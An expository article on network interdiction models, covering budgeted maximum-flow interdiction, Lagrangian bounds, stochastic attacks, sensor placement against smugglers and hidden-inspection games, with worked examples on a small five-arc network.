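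The best cut to attack need not be a minimum cut at all. Suppose larger bridges take more air sorties to destroy: one for a-b, two each for s-b and b-t, and three each for s-a and a-t. Solving the knapsack problem for each cut and each number of sorties gives the capacity left:

| Source's group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| s, a | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
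| s, b | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| s, a, b | 9 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Flow left | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With one sortie, the interdictor can't destroy any arc of either minimum cut. The only useful target is a-b, which belongs to a cut with an initial capacity of 10.

Checking every cut this way is impractical on a large network, since n nodes besides s and t can give 2ⁿ cuts. The problem remains NP-hard even when removing any arc takes one unit of the interdictor's budget, which makes the knapsack step trivial.

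### Putting a price on the budget

The budget makes the problem hard, because without it the interdictor would only have to find a minimum cut. Lagrangian relaxation lets the interdictor spend any amount, but adds a penalty of λ for each unit above the budget B and a credit of λ for each unit below it. A plan within the budget never incurs a net penalty, so for any λ ≥ 0, the minimum of the relaxed problem is a lower bound on the flow that the interdictor must leave.

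The bound is easy to compute. Each arc in the chosen cut adds its capacity u to the total if the interdictor leaves it alone, or λr if the interdictor destroys it. The interdictor picks whichever is smaller, so finding the best cut is an ordinary minimum-cut problem in which each arc has capacity min(u, λr). If f(λ) is the maximum flow with these capacities, the bound is f(λ) − λB.

With the sortie costs above and a price of 2, every arc counts for its full capacity, so f(2) = 9 and the bound is 9 − 2B. This bound is exact for budgets of 0, 2 and 3 sorties. With a price of 1.5, the capacities of s-a, s-b, a-b, a-t and b-t become 4.5, 3, 1.5, 4.5 and 3. The maximum flow is 7.5 and the bound is 7.5 − 1.5B, which is exact for 3 and 5 sorties. The best bound at any price is 7 for one sortie, where the true value is 8, and 1.5 for four sorties, where the true value is 3.

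*Efficiently Interdicting A Time-Expanded Transshipment Network* (Derbes, 1997) used the method as a heuristic. It searched for the price that gave the highest bound and kept the best plan it found within the budget. The heuristic found optimal plans for 7 of 12 test networks.

Royset and Wood close the remaining gap by listing cuts. With a budget of four sorties, the three-sortie plan is feasible and leaves a flow of 3, so only cuts that might leave less than 3 need checking. With a Lagrange multiplier of 1.5 per sortie, the cut around s and a has an adjusted capacity of 9. Subtracting 6 for the four sorties gives a lower bound of 3, which rules this cut out. The other three cuts each have a bound of 1.5, but solving their knapsack problems gives 3, 4 and 4, so the fourth sortie does not reduce the flow any further.

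Let λ be the price that gives the highest bound, and L the smallest priced capacity of any cut at that price. Cong and Tian (2026), in *A Lagrangian Approach to Interdiction of Linear Minimization Problems*, prove that if the budget is too small to stop all movement, the cut used by an optimal plan has a priced capacity below 2L at λ. The list therefore only needs to include cuts below that limit.

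1. The bound L − λB is then positive, so λB is less than L.
2. At least one optimal solution of the priced problem stays within the budget. If they all overspent, a slightly higher price would give a higher bound.
3. That solution leaves at most L of undestroyed capacity, so the true optimum is also at most L.
4. In the cut used by an optimal plan, the undestroyed arcs count for at most L and the destroyed ones for at most λB. The total is less than 2L.

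Listing every cut below the limit works well if the interdictor wants to split a two-way network into any two parts, with no fixed source or sink. The number of these cuts grows no faster than the cube of the number of nodes, so a computer can list them all and get as close to the optimum as desired in polynomial time. With a fixed source and sink, the list can be exponentially long. For example, if each of n intermediate nodes has one arc from the source and one arc of equal capacity and cost to the sink, all 2ⁿ cuts have the same capacity and cost.

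### The frontier of budget against flow

A military planner may not know in advance how many sorties will be available, so Royset and Wood solve the problem for every number of sorties at once. They look for the efficient frontier, the set of plans for which leaving less flow would take more sorties and using fewer sorties would leave more flow. In the example, these plans use 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 sorties and leave 9, 8, 5, 3 and 0 truckloads, respectively. No plan with four sorties is on the frontier because a fourth sortie can't reduce the flow below what the best plan with three leaves.

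The frontier isn't convex, because the first sortie removes 1 truckload and the second removes 3. Searching with prices finds only points on the frontier's lower convex boundary, so it misses the one-sortie plan. Royset and Wood's algorithm first uses prices to find the plans it can, then lists cuts for the remaining budgets. It also changes the capacities slightly so that no two arcs have the same ratio of capacity to cost. When many arcs share a ratio, a small change in price makes them all worth destroying at once, and the calculation skips the budgets in between.

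Royset and Wood compared their algorithm with one that used the same prices but gave the remaining budgets to a commercial solver. On three kinds of grid network, with up to 3,200 nodes besides the source and sink, their algorithm was on average 24, 42 and 119 times faster. On two sets of problems using the roads of Maryland, Virginia and Washington, D.C., a network of 9,876 one-way segments, it was 30 and 15 times faster. The advantage shrank when the algorithm had to list many cuts. In one road problem, it examined an average of 959 cuts per budget and took 8.5 seconds, while the solver-based version took 14.2. Allowing plans within 5% of the optimum instead of 1% reduced the algorithm's time from 8.5 seconds to 0.7.

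The frontier stays irregular even if the interdictor can reduce capacities by any amount, although the same freedom made the shortest-path game easy. Wirschem, Bochkarev and Ruzika (2026), in *Bi-Objective Approach to Parametric Max-Flow Interdiction*, study this case with a limit on how far each arc's capacity can fall. If each unit of capacity costs the same to remove, spending on one cut reduces its capacity at a steady rate until all its arcs reach their limits. Spending more then has no effect until the budget is large enough to reduce another cut below that capacity. The frontier can therefore alternate between sloped and flat sections, and on some networks the number of bends grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

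### Learning from the evader's flows

Benders decomposition, which adds the evader's paths one at a time in the shortest-path game, works here with whole flows. In each round the interdictor picks a plan, and the evader answers with the best flow in the penalty form. That flow gives a lower bound on the result of any plan, namely the flow's value minus whatever it sends over destroyed arcs. The evader's original flow of 9 gives

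z ≥ 9 − 6x_sa − 3x_sb − x_ab − 5x_at − 4x_bt,

where z is the flow left after the attack. With one removal, the right-hand side is lowest for s-a, at 3. The evader can indeed still send 3 after losing s-a, so the search ends there.

Larger networks usually have many maximum flows, and some give weaker bounds than others. If either of two roads could carry all the traffic and the evader puts everything on one, the bound can't rule out that destroying that road would stop all traffic, but if the evader splits the traffic evenly, the bound shows that destroying one road removes at most half. Cormican therefore had the evader's calculation spread its maximum flow as widely as possible. On a network of 900 nodes with nine removals, the ordinary loop had not finished after 40 rounds and six hours. With spreading, it finished in 7 rounds and under two and a half minutes. On a 100-node network with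 six removals, however, spreading doubled the number of rounds from 8 to 16.

### Attacks that may fail

An attack can fail, as when a bomb misses or a patrol finds nothing. Cormican and his co-authors therefore assume that each attack either destroys its arc, with a known probability, or leaves it intact. The interdictor chooses targets before knowing which attacks will work. The evader sees the outcome and then sends the greatest flow that the surviving arcs allow. The interdictor aims to minimise the expected maximum flow, which is the average of these flows weighted by their probabilities.

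The chance that an attack fails can change the best target. If attacks on s-a succeed half the time, attacking it leaves an expected flow of ½ × 3 + ½ × 9 = 6. If attacks on a-t succeed nine times in ten, attacking it leaves 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5, so a-t becomes the better target.

Failures also matter when all arcs are equally hard to hit. With two certain removals, the interdictor in the example has three ways to stop all flow. If each attack succeeds with probability ½, independently of the other, they are no longer equally good:

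| Arcs attacked | Both succeed | Only the first succeeds | Only the second succeeds | Both fail | Expected flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-a, s-b | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 4.5 |
| a-t, b-t | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| s-a, b-t | 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4.25 |

Attacking s-a and b-t is better than attacking any other pair of arcs. The path s-a-b-t includes both arcs, so a truckload on it gets through only if both attacks fail.

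Each additional attack doubles the number of outcomes. For a handful of attacks, a computer can find one plan's expected flow exactly, with one maximum-flow calculation per outcome, but it can't do this for every possible plan. Cormican and his co-authors avoid most of these calculations by computing an upper and a lower bound on a plan's expected flow, one from each form of the game.

Setting each attacked arc's capacity to its average and computing the maximum flow gives an upper bound on the average maximum flow. This holds because the maximum flow is the smallest of the cut capacities, and the smallest of several averages is at least as large as the average of the smallest values. For the attack on s-a and b-t, the average capacities are 3 and 2, and the maximum flow with these capacities is 5.

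For the lower bound, the arcs keep their full capacities, and each truckload loses ½ for every attacked arc it crosses. This is the penalty form with the attacks replaced by their average success, and the evader must choose a single flow for all outcomes. In the real game the evader can choose a new flow after each outcome, and so does at least as well. Here the best single flow sends 5 truckloads along s-a-t and 3 along s-b-t. Each truckload is worth ½, so the payoff is 4.

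The true value, 4.25, lies between the bounds of 4 and 5. The method narrows this gap by splitting the outcomes into groups and computing both bounds within each. The bounds on the flow are 1.5 and 2 if the attack on s-a succeeds, and both are 7 if it fails. Averaging the two cases gives bounds of 4.25 and 4.5 on the expected flow. The algorithm chooses the plan with the lowest lower bound, splits the group that accounts for most of the gap, and repeats until the bounds are close enough.

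Cormican's thesis tested the algorithm on a network of 100 nodes and 180 arcs, 84 of them open to attack, with a success probability of ½. On a 1990s workstation, the algorithm found the optimal plan for three attacks in 24 seconds and for six in about 25 minutes. Both plans differed by only one arc from the plan that would be best if attacks always succeeded. For three attacks, the expected flow was 162.5, and using average capacities gave 165. The thesis lists 130 and 180 for six attacks, but the 180 looks like a mistake, since three extra attacks can't increase the flow. The 1998 paper reports successful runs on networks of about the same size.

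Later researchers have used the bounds in other ways. Sanchez and Wood (2001), in a talk also titled *Stochastic Network Interdiction*, first find one good plan and compute its upper bound. They then list every plan whose lower bound is no higher, because no other plan can be optimal, and compare the listed plans by simulation. On a ten-by-ten grid with a success probability of 0.9, Sanchez and Wood obtained these results:

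| Attacks | Plans listed | Bounds on the expected flow | Best plan's estimated flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 124.1 to 133.7 | 129.3 |
| 7 | 20 | 98.6 to 108.8 | 103.3 |
| 8 | 27 | 74.3 to 84.5 | 79.6 |
| 9 | 41 | 55.3 to 66.8 | 61.9 |

The grid has about 300 arcs, so there are roughly a trillion ways to choose six of them, but the bounds leave only six plans to simulate.

Janjarassuk and Linderoth (2006), in *Reformulation and Sampling to Solve a Stochastic Network Interdiction Problem*, instead draw a random sample of outcomes and solve one large integer program for the sample. Another approach gives an exact solution by grouping outcomes that leave the same maximum flow. One test network from Cormican and his co-authors has 24 arcs open to attack and therefore more than 16 million possible outcomes, but only ten different maximum flows. *Scenario Aggregation using Binary Decision Diagrams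 for Stochastic Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2017) builds an exact program from such groups. The interdictor can reuse the groups for any budget or success probability, but the program was still hard for commercial solvers to solve.

In these models the interdictor chooses where to attack but cannot change the probability that an attack succeeds. *A Successive Refinement for Solving Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Random Capacities* (2024) lets the interdictor vary the effort put into each arc, which changes the probability that the arc fails.

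Even when the expected flow is low, there can be a substantial risk of a large delivery. When capacities are uncertain, an interdictor may prefer to minimise the level that the flow has only a 5% chance of exceeding, as in *Successive Quadratic Upper-Bounding for Discrete Mean-Risk Minimization and Network Interdiction* (2017). In that paper's example, if the interdictor did nothing, this level was more than twice the ordinary maximum flow. Chauhan, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Maximum Flow Network Interdiction Considering Uncertainties in Arc Capacity*, plan for unfavourable values of both the capacities and the costs of attack. In their simulations, the maximum flow under such plans was up to 89.5% lower than under plans that ignored the uncertainty.

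## Detecting an evader who can see the sensors

A smuggler with a single package needs only one open path, so reducing a network's capacity does little to stop the trip. The interdictor tries to detect it instead. In maximum-reliability path interdiction, the interdictor installs sensors on arcs within its budget. The evader sees the sensors and takes the path with the highest probability of avoiding detection. The interdictor places the sensors to make that probability as low as possible.

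Let p be the probability that the evader crosses an arc undetected when it has no sensor, and q the smaller probability when it has one. Even p can be below 1, since ordinary police may stop the evader anywhere. The evasion probability of a path is

(product of p over its arcs without a sensor) × (product of q over its arcs with a sensor).

As before, the formula assumes that sensors on different arcs succeed or fail independently.

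In the example network, p is 1 on every arc, and q is 1 minus the detection probability. The table gives a best plan for each number of sensors, with the evasion probability of each path.

| Sensors | Arcs | s-a-t | s-b-t | s-a-b-t | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b-t | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | s-a, b-t | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.25 |
| 3 | s-b, a-b, a-t | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
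| 4 | s-a, s-b, a-b, a-t | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | all | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.625 |

The evader can always avoid a single visible sensor, because no arc lies on all three paths. Two sensors help only if they form a cut. Each of the three two-arc cuts gives a detection probability of 0.25, because the evader can take a path with only one sensor, which misses three times in four.

The best three sensors form the cut around s and a. Every other set of three detects the evader with probability at most 0.25, and the best three include none of the best pairs. An interdictor who installs a best pair this year therefore gains nothing by adding a third sensor next year unless they also move at least one of the first two.

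### Turning products into lengths

Let p be the probability that an evader crosses an arc undetected, and q the probability when the arc has a sensor. Each arc has length −ln p, and a sensor adds ln(p/q). Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the length of a path is minus the logarithm of its evasion probability, so the shortest path has the highest evasion probability. Samanta and Reddy (2025), in *A Dynamic Programming Approach to Evader Pathfinding in Static Pursuit Scenarios*, used this conversion to find routes past defenders in fixed positions. On simulated grids, their routes gave the evader a much better chance of survival than the shortest routes by distance.

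With one known evader, the interdictor's problem becomes the shortest-path interdiction problem of Israeli and Wood. In the example, a sensor adds 0.288 to the length of s-a or b-t and 0.693 to the length of s-b or a-t. The best placement of three sensors makes the shortest path 0.693 long, which converts back to an evasion probability of 0.5.

The sensor on a-b catches everyone, so its q is 0 and the delay would be infinite. Towle and Luedtke (2017) point out in *New Solution Approaches for the Maximum-Reliability Stochastic Network Interdiction Problem* that the conversion isn't valid for such arcs. With one evader, a long finite delay can sometimes replace the infinite one, as it did for destroyed roads. In the example, the evader can take s-a-t with an evasion probability of 0.375 even with sensors everywhere, so a delay of −ln 0.375 ≈ 0.98 on a-b is enough to make that arc unattractive.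 This substitution fails if the interdictor can close every path with perfect sensors.

The conversion also fails, for a different reason, when the interdictor faces several possible evaders and wants to minimise their average evasion probability. Suppose two evaders are equally likely. Their evasion probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 under one plan, and both are 0.4 under another. The second plan is better because it lowers the average evasion probability from 0.5 to 0.4. But the average path length is 1.20 under the first plan and 0.92 under the second, so an interdictor who maximised average length would choose the first. This happens because lowering an evader's chances from 1 to 0.1 adds as much length as lowering them from 0.1 to 0.01, although it prevents ten times as many escapes.

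### An evader of unknown origin

Morton, Pan and Saeger (2007), in *Models for Nuclear Smuggling Interdiction*, therefore worked with the probabilities themselves. The interdictor first installs the sensors, knowing only how likely each pair of origin and destination is. A pair is then drawn at random, and the evader, with full knowledge of the sensors, takes the path most likely to avoid detection. The interdictor minimises the evader's average probability of avoiding detection, weighted by how likely each pair is. Full knowledge is a cautious assumption, and other versions of the model give the evader partial or mistaken information.

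Uncertainty about the evader's origin can change the value of a plan considerably. Suppose the evader in the example is equally likely to start from s or b and still wants to reach t. Sensors on s-a and s-b, one of the best pairs before, cannot detect an evader who starts from b, so the average detection probability is 0.125. Sensors on s-a and b-t still achieve 0.25. A third sensor no longer helps. The old best three detect half of the evaders from s and none from b, which again averages 0.25. With four sensors, on every arc except s-a, the interdictor reaches 0.375.

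### The evader's problem as a flow with losses

To get a single program, Morton, Pan and Saeger treat the evader's trip as a flow that leaks. The derivation resembles the one for maximum flow, including the step that moves the interdictor's plan into the payoff:

1. Send one unit of flow from the evader's origin. On each arc only a fraction p of the flow continues, or q if the arc has a sensor. The amount that arrives along a path equals the path's evasion probability. As in the shortest-path game, splitting the unit among several paths doesn't help the evader.
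2. Replace each arc from i to j by two parallel copies, one that passes a fraction p and one that passes q. If the arc has a sensor, the evader should have to use the q copy.
3. Instead of closing the p copy, charge a fee for using it. Let u_j be the best evasion probability from j to the destination when there are no sensors at all. For each unit that enters the p copy of an arc with a sensor, subtract (p − q)u_j from the payoff. The p copy delivers p − q more to node j than the q copy, and each unit at j is worth at most u_j at the destination, so the fee cancels any advantage.
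4. Take the dual. It has one label π_i per node, and with a definite plan the best labels are the evader's highest evasion probabilities from each node to the destination. Both players' problems are now minimisations, and they merge.

With x_ij = 1 now standing for a sensor, and r_ij and B as before, the final program is:

minimise the weighted average, over all possible evaders, of π at the evader's origin, subject to

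- π_i ≥ p_ij π_j − (p_ij − q_ij) u_j x_ij for every arc and every evader
- π_i ≥ q_ij π_j for every arc that can hold a sensor, and every evader
- π = 1 at each evader's destination
- Σ r_ij x_ij ≤ B, and every x_ij is 0 or 1

Each evader has its own set of labels, but x is the same for all evaders. If an arc has no sensor, the first constraint reduces to π_i ≥ p_ij π_j. If it has one, the second constraint is at least as strong as the first, which becomes redundant.

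With the best three sensors in the example, we can find the labels by working backwards from t. The label of t is 1. From b the evader can cross b-t without meeting a sensor, so π_b is also 1. From a the evader can take a-t, which gives 0.5, or a-b, which gives 0, so π_a is 0.5. Both ways out of s then give 0.5, which is the value of the plan.

The program would also be correct with 1 in place of u_j, because no evasion probability exceeds 1. Pan and Morton (2008), in *Minimizing a stochastic maximum-reliability path*, improved it by using u_j, which tightens the fractional bounds, as short artificial delays do in the shortest-path game.

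The program grows quickly, since every possible evader adds a label for each node. Towle and Luedtke shrank it by noticing that if p and q don't depend on where a trip began, neither do the evader's prospects from a given node, so all evaders bound for the same destination can share one set of labels. In their tests, solving this smaller program directly was faster than solving the original or using a state-of-the-art version of Benders decomposition. They also developed a method that adds the evaders' paths as needed. It performed about as well and still works when p and q differ for every pair of origin and destination, but it is much harder to implement. The problem is now also a standard test for general-purpose methods, such as those in *Disjunctive Benders Decomposition* (2025).

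### Sensors at a single border

The model becomes much simpler if sensors can be placed only at the border crossings of one country and every evader crosses that border once. For each evader and each crossing, Nehme multiplies the highest evasion probability from the origin to the crossing, the highest evasion probability from the crossing to the destination, and the crossing's own p or q. These products replace the rest of the road network, leaving a bipartite network with the possible evaders on one side and the crossings on the other. Each evader picks the crossing with the highest product.

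Imperfect sensors add no real difficulty here. Let m be an evader's best evasion probability when every crossing has a sensor. No plan can reduce this evader's probability below m, because the crossing that gives m with a sensor gives more without one. One can therefore subtract m from the evader's probability at each crossing without a sensor, replace any negative result with 0, and treat all sensors as perfect. This changes the average evasion probability by the same amount for every plan, so the best plan stays the same.

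If the interdictor knows which evader is coming and all sensors cost the same, the best strategy is to put sensors on that evader's favourite crossings, in order of preference, until the budget runs out. With several possible evaders who rank the crossings differently, the problem is NP-hard even when all sensors cost the same and all evaders are equally likely, a result that Nehme credits to Pan.

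Evaders who rank the crossings in the same order cause no such conflict. They all choose the same crossing under any plan, so the interdictor can merge them into one evader with averaged probabilities. This likely applies to two smugglers on the same route who differ only in how well they shield their cargo, provided the shielding doesn't affect their chance of evasion where there is no sensor.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 40% chance that the evader has to use a tunnel and a 60% chance that the evader can use either of two bridges. A sensor catches every evader who passes it, and all other evaders get through. If the interdictor has one sensor, it should go in the tunnel, where it catches 40% of evaders. Two sensors should go on the two bridges, where they catch 60%. Putting only one on a bridge would catch nobody there, because the evader would see it and take the other bridge.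 Three sensors cover all the routes. The best plans for one and three sensors therefore include the tunnel, but the best plan for two does not.

### Step inequalities

Solvers do poorly on the plain form of the border model because fractions of sensors look far too effective. For example, suppose one evader has evasion probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 at crossings A, B and C, and the interdictor can buy one perfect sensor. The best place for the sensor is A, which leaves the evader with a probability of 0.5 at B. If θ is the evader's best evasion probability and x_A, x_B and x_C are the amounts of sensor at each crossing, the plain constraints are θ ≥ 0.9(1 − x_A), θ ≥ 0.5(1 − x_B) and θ ≥ 0.4(1 − x_C). A solver that may divide the sensor puts about 0.60 of it at A, 0.29 at B and 0.11 at C, and gets a lower bound of 0.36, compared with the true value of 0.5.

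A step inequality follows the evader down the list of crossings:

θ ≥ 0.9 − 0.4x_A − 0.1x_B − 0.4x_C.

Each coefficient is the drop in value from one crossing to the next best, or to 0 for the last crossing. Closing A lowers θ by 0.4, closing B as well lowers it by another 0.1, and closing C too removes the last 0.4. If a plan leaves A open but closes others, the right-hand side is smaller than the true θ, so the inequality never excludes a permitted plan. No coefficient exceeds 0.4, so one sensor can't reduce θ below 0.5, however the solver divides it. The solver can stop there because 0.5 is the true answer.

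Any subset of the crossings gives a step inequality, so a large problem has too many to include at the start. Solvers add them when a fractional plan violates them. Nehme proves that sorting is enough to find the most violated one. The solver goes down the evader's ranking, keeps the top crossing, and keeps any other crossing only if its fraction of a sensor is smaller than that of every crossing above it. For the fractions 0.60, 0.29 and 0.11, this rule keeps all three crossings, and the resulting inequality raises the required θ at that plan from 0.36 to about 0.59.

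Nehme also found a compact program that gives as strong a fractional bound as adding every step inequality would. For each evader and crossing, it has a variable that can equal 1 only if that crossing and every crossing the evader prefers to it have sensors. The interdictor maximises the total drop in evasion probability that these variables represent.

Replacing the budget limit with a price per sensor turns this program into a minimum-cut problem, which a computer can solve quickly without branching. As in the flow game, varying the price finds only some of the efficient plans. In the border model these plans are also nested, so each contains all the sensors of the cheaper ones. In the example with the tunnel and the bridges, the method finds the plans with no sensors, with a sensor at the tunnel alone, and with sensors at all three crossings, but it misses the best plan for two sensors.

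Later work extended the inequalities. Pan and Morton generalised them to networks in which an evader may pass several sensors on one trip. Sullivan, Smith and Morton's *Convex hull representation of the deterministic bipartite network interdiction problem* (2014) studies the convex hull of the border problem without uncertainty about the evader. The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains all permitted whole-number solutions, so constraints that describe it exactly give the tightest possible linear bounds.

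### Several sensors of the same type

The independence assumption is weakest when an evader passes several sensors that work the same way. If a lead container hides a package from one radiation detector, it will probably hide the package from an identical detector down the road.

Suppose half of all packages are shielded, and a sensor catches every unshielded package but no shielded one. Its detection probability is 0.5. For two such sensors in a row, the product formula gives an evasion probability of 0.25, but the true probability is 0.5 because the second sensor misses every package that the first one missed.

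In the example network, assuming independence has no effect on the result for the best three sensors, since each path crosses exactly one of them. It matters with five sensors, where the detection probability of 0.625 comes from multiplying evasion probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5 on both s-a-t and s-b-t. If everyone who gets past the stronger sensor also gets past the weaker one, the evasion probability on these paths is 0.5, and the last two sensors add nothing. An interdictor who trusts the formula may therefore spend too much on second and third layers of the same equipment.

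Kobza and Jacobson (1996), in *Addressing the Dependency Problem in Access Security System Architecture Design*, called dependence between devices a critical practical issue for systems such as airport security. They defined a measure of dependence between two devices and worked out how it changes the system's error probabilities. Most interdiction models still assume independence. For example, *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (2026) treats detections by different sensors as independent once the intruder's path is fixed.

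Treating shielded and unshielded smugglers as different evaders removes part of the problem. Nehme does this by drawing the type and mass of the material and its shielding at random, along with the origin and destination. In the case above, a shielded smuggler passes both sensors with probability 1 and an unshielded one with probability 0, so the average is the correct 0.5. Detections at different sensors then have to be independent only for smugglers with the same cargo and shielding, which is easier to believe. This assumption could still fail if, for example, all the detectors share a faulty alarm setting. The border model is less prone to this error because no evader in it passes more than one sensor.

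## Detecting an evader who cannot see the inspections

A hidden inspector puts all three paths in the example network at risk, whereas a single visible sensor achieves nothing. Washburn and Wood solved the game with hidden inspections, in which both players move simultaneously, in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (1995), with drug routes in Latin America in mind. Both players randomise, and the evader may know how likely the interdictor is to inspect each arc, but not which arc it is inspecting today. The payoff is the probability of detection, which is d_ij if the evader's path includes the inspected arc from i to j, and 0 otherwise. The evader can meet at most one inspection per trip, so the model doesn't need to assume that detections are independent.

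### Too many paths to list

A linear program can solve the game from the table of payoffs, which has one row per arc and one column per route. The table is tiny for the example, but the number of columns quickly becomes unmanageable on larger networks. Machado and Sinotti (2004), in *Conflito em Redes*, used a medium-sized test network with about 58,000 routes. Zhuang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games*, counted 92 routes on a network of 16 nodes. Raising the limit on route length from 8 to 10 increased the number of routes from 1,955 to 20,029 on a network of 64 nodes. They couldn't list the routes on a network of 10,000 nodes.

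Fortunately, the evader's risk depends only on how often they use each arc, and a network usually has far fewer arcs than paths.

### From path probabilities to a maximum flow

Washburn and Wood showed that network-flow methods solve the game in polynomial time. The evader's side works as follows:

1. The probabilities that the evader assigns to the paths add up to 1, so they form one unit of flow from s to t. The flow on an arc is the probability that the evader uses it.
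2. An interdictor who inspects the arc from i to j catches the evader with probability d_ij times the flow on that arc. The evader wants the largest of these products to be as small as possible. Call it v. The flow on each arc is then at most v/d_ij.
3. Divide every flow by v. The total is now 1/v, and the flow on each arc is at most 1/d_ij.
4. Making v as small as possible means making 1/v as large as possible. The evader is therefore looking for a maximum flow in a network where each arc has capacity 1/d_ij. If that flow has value F, the value of the game is 1/F.

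An arc that the interdictor can't inspect has unlimited capacity. If a whole path consists of such arcs, F is infinite and the evader is never at risk.

In the example, the capacities of s-a, s-b, a-b, a-t and b-t become 4, 2, 1, 2 and 4. The cut around s has capacity 6, the one around s and a has 5, the one around s and b has 8, and the one around s, a and b has 6. The smallest capacity is 5, so the maximum flow is 5 and the value of the game is 0.2. One maximum flow sends 2 units along s-a-t, 2 along s-b-t and 1 along s-a-b-t. Dividing these amounts by 5 gives the probabilities with which the evader takes each path, which are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

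The evader can carry out this plan without a list of paths. After removing any flow that circulates in a loop, the evader can choose the next arc at each node at random, in proportion to the flow on it. In the example, 3 of the 5 units leave s towards a, so the evader goes to a with probability 0.6. From a, they go to b with probability 1/3, so the path s-a-b-t has probability 0.2.

### How the interdictor divides its time

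The interdictor inspects only the arcs of a minimum cut, each with a probability proportional to 1/d_ij. The values of 1/d_ij over the cut add up to F, so the inspection probability of an arc is 1/(d_ij F). Every path crosses the cut at least once, and at that crossing the interdictor detects the evader with probability d_ij × 1/(d_ij F) = 1/F. The interdictor's plan therefore guarantees a detection probability of at least 1/F, and since the evader's plan keeps it to at most 1/F, both plans are optimal.

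In the example, the minimum cut consists of arcs s-b, a-b and a-t, which the interdictor inspects with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The last column below gives the probability of detection if the interdictor always inspected the arc in that row and the evader kept to its plan.

| Arc | Detection probability | How often inspected | How often used | Result of always inspecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
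| s-a | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| s-b | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| a-b | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| a-t | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| b-t | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

No number in the last column exceeds 0.2, so the interdictor can't gain by deviating. It would do worse inspecting s-a or b-t, although the evader uses those arcs most. The evader can't gain either, because each path crosses exactly one arc of the cut, where the risk is 0.4 × 0.5 or 0.2 × 1, both 0.2.

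The interdictor spends twice as much time at s-b, where an inspection catches half of the evaders who pass, as at a-b, where it catches all of them. A less effective inspection point needs more visits to be equally dangerous, and the evader would exploit any arc of the cut that was safer than the others. If the interdictor divided its time equally, the risk would be 1/3 on a-b but only 1/6 on s-b and a-t, so the evader would avoid a-b. If it spent half its time at a-b and a quarter at each of the other two arcs, the evader could get through on either of those with a risk of 1/8.

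This applies only within the cut. Good inspection points are attractive when choosing the cut because they have low capacities. Machado and Sinotti compare them to congested roads, which divert the evader's traffic.

Better equipment can change which cut is best. Suppose the interdictor can make inspections perfect on one arc. Upgrading s-b or a-t, which it already inspects, raises the value from 0.2 to 0.25, but upgrading s-a or b-t, which it does not currently inspect, raises it to 1/3. With perfect inspections on s-a, for example, the cut around s has a capacity of 1 + 2 = 3, so the interdictor moves its inspections to that cut.

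### Unknown origins and destinations

If the evader can choose among several starting points, one adds an artificial source and joins it to each of them by an arc that the interdictor cannot inspect. An artificial sink handles several destinations in the same way. Suppose the evader in the example can start from s or b. Every cut must now have both s and b in the source's group. Two cuts meet this condition, and the smaller consists of a-t and b-t, with capacity 6. The value falls to 1/6, and the interdictor spends a third of its time on a-t and two thirds on b-t.

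Sometimes the evader can't choose how to divide the flow among origins and destinations. Machado and Sinotti consider trafficking in which the interdictor has estimates of how much each place produces and consumes. Each origin and destination must then handle a fixed share of the total flow, and an ordinary maximum flow may violate these shares. Their algorithm starts with an upper bound on the total flow and caps each origin and destination at its share of that bound. It then computes the maximum flow, uses the result as the new bound, and repeats until the bound stops falling.

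Suppose 90% of evaders start from s and 10% from b. At most 6 units can enter t, so the first bound is 6, which limits the flow to 5.4 from s and 0.6 from b. Only 5 units can leave s, so the total flow is 5.6. The next two rounds give 5.56 and 5.556. Machado and Sinotti prove that the bounds converge to the largest flow that keeps the 90/10 split, which is 5/0.9 here, so the value is 0.18. The interdictor can achieve this with its original plan for s, which catches 20% of the evaders from s and none from b.

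### Several inspectors

When r inspectors work on different arcs, the evader can keep the same mixture of paths. Each inspector catches the evader with probability at most 1/F, so the total detection probability is at most r/F. The interdictor reaches this limit by multiplying its inspection probabilities by r, if none of the resulting probabilities exceeds 1. With two inspectors in the example, the inspection probabilities become 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8, and the detection probability doubles to 0.4.

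The interdictor still has to turn these probabilities into a daily schedule for the two inspectors. One way is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line, so that s-b runs from 0 to 0.8, a-b from 0.8 to 1.2, and a-t from 1.2 to 2. Each day the interdictor draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and sends one inspector to the arc at u and the other to the arc at u + 1. No segment is longer than 1, so the inspectors never go to the same arc. In the example, they inspect s-b and a-t on 60% of days, s-b and a-b on 20%, and a-b and a-t on 20%.

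With three inspectors, the rule would require inspecting s-b 120% of the time, which is impossible, so the true value is below 3/F = 0.6. If inspections succeed independently, the value is 7/13, or about 0.54. One inspector is always on s-b and another on a-t, and the third goes to a-b with probability 5/13 and to s-a and b-t with probability 4/13 each. The evader takes s-a-b-t only one time in 13 and splits the other trips equally between the other two paths.

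The result is simpler if every inspection catches everyone. All capacities are then 1, and F equals k, the number of arcs in the smallest cut. In *Strategic Security Placement in Network Domains with Applications to Transit Security*, Tsai, Yin and colleagues prove that r inspectors, with r no greater than k, catch the evader with probability r/k. The interdictor can guarantee this by inspecting r randomly chosen arcs of the cut. It can't do better, because the network has k paths that share no arc, and r inspectors can block at most r of them.

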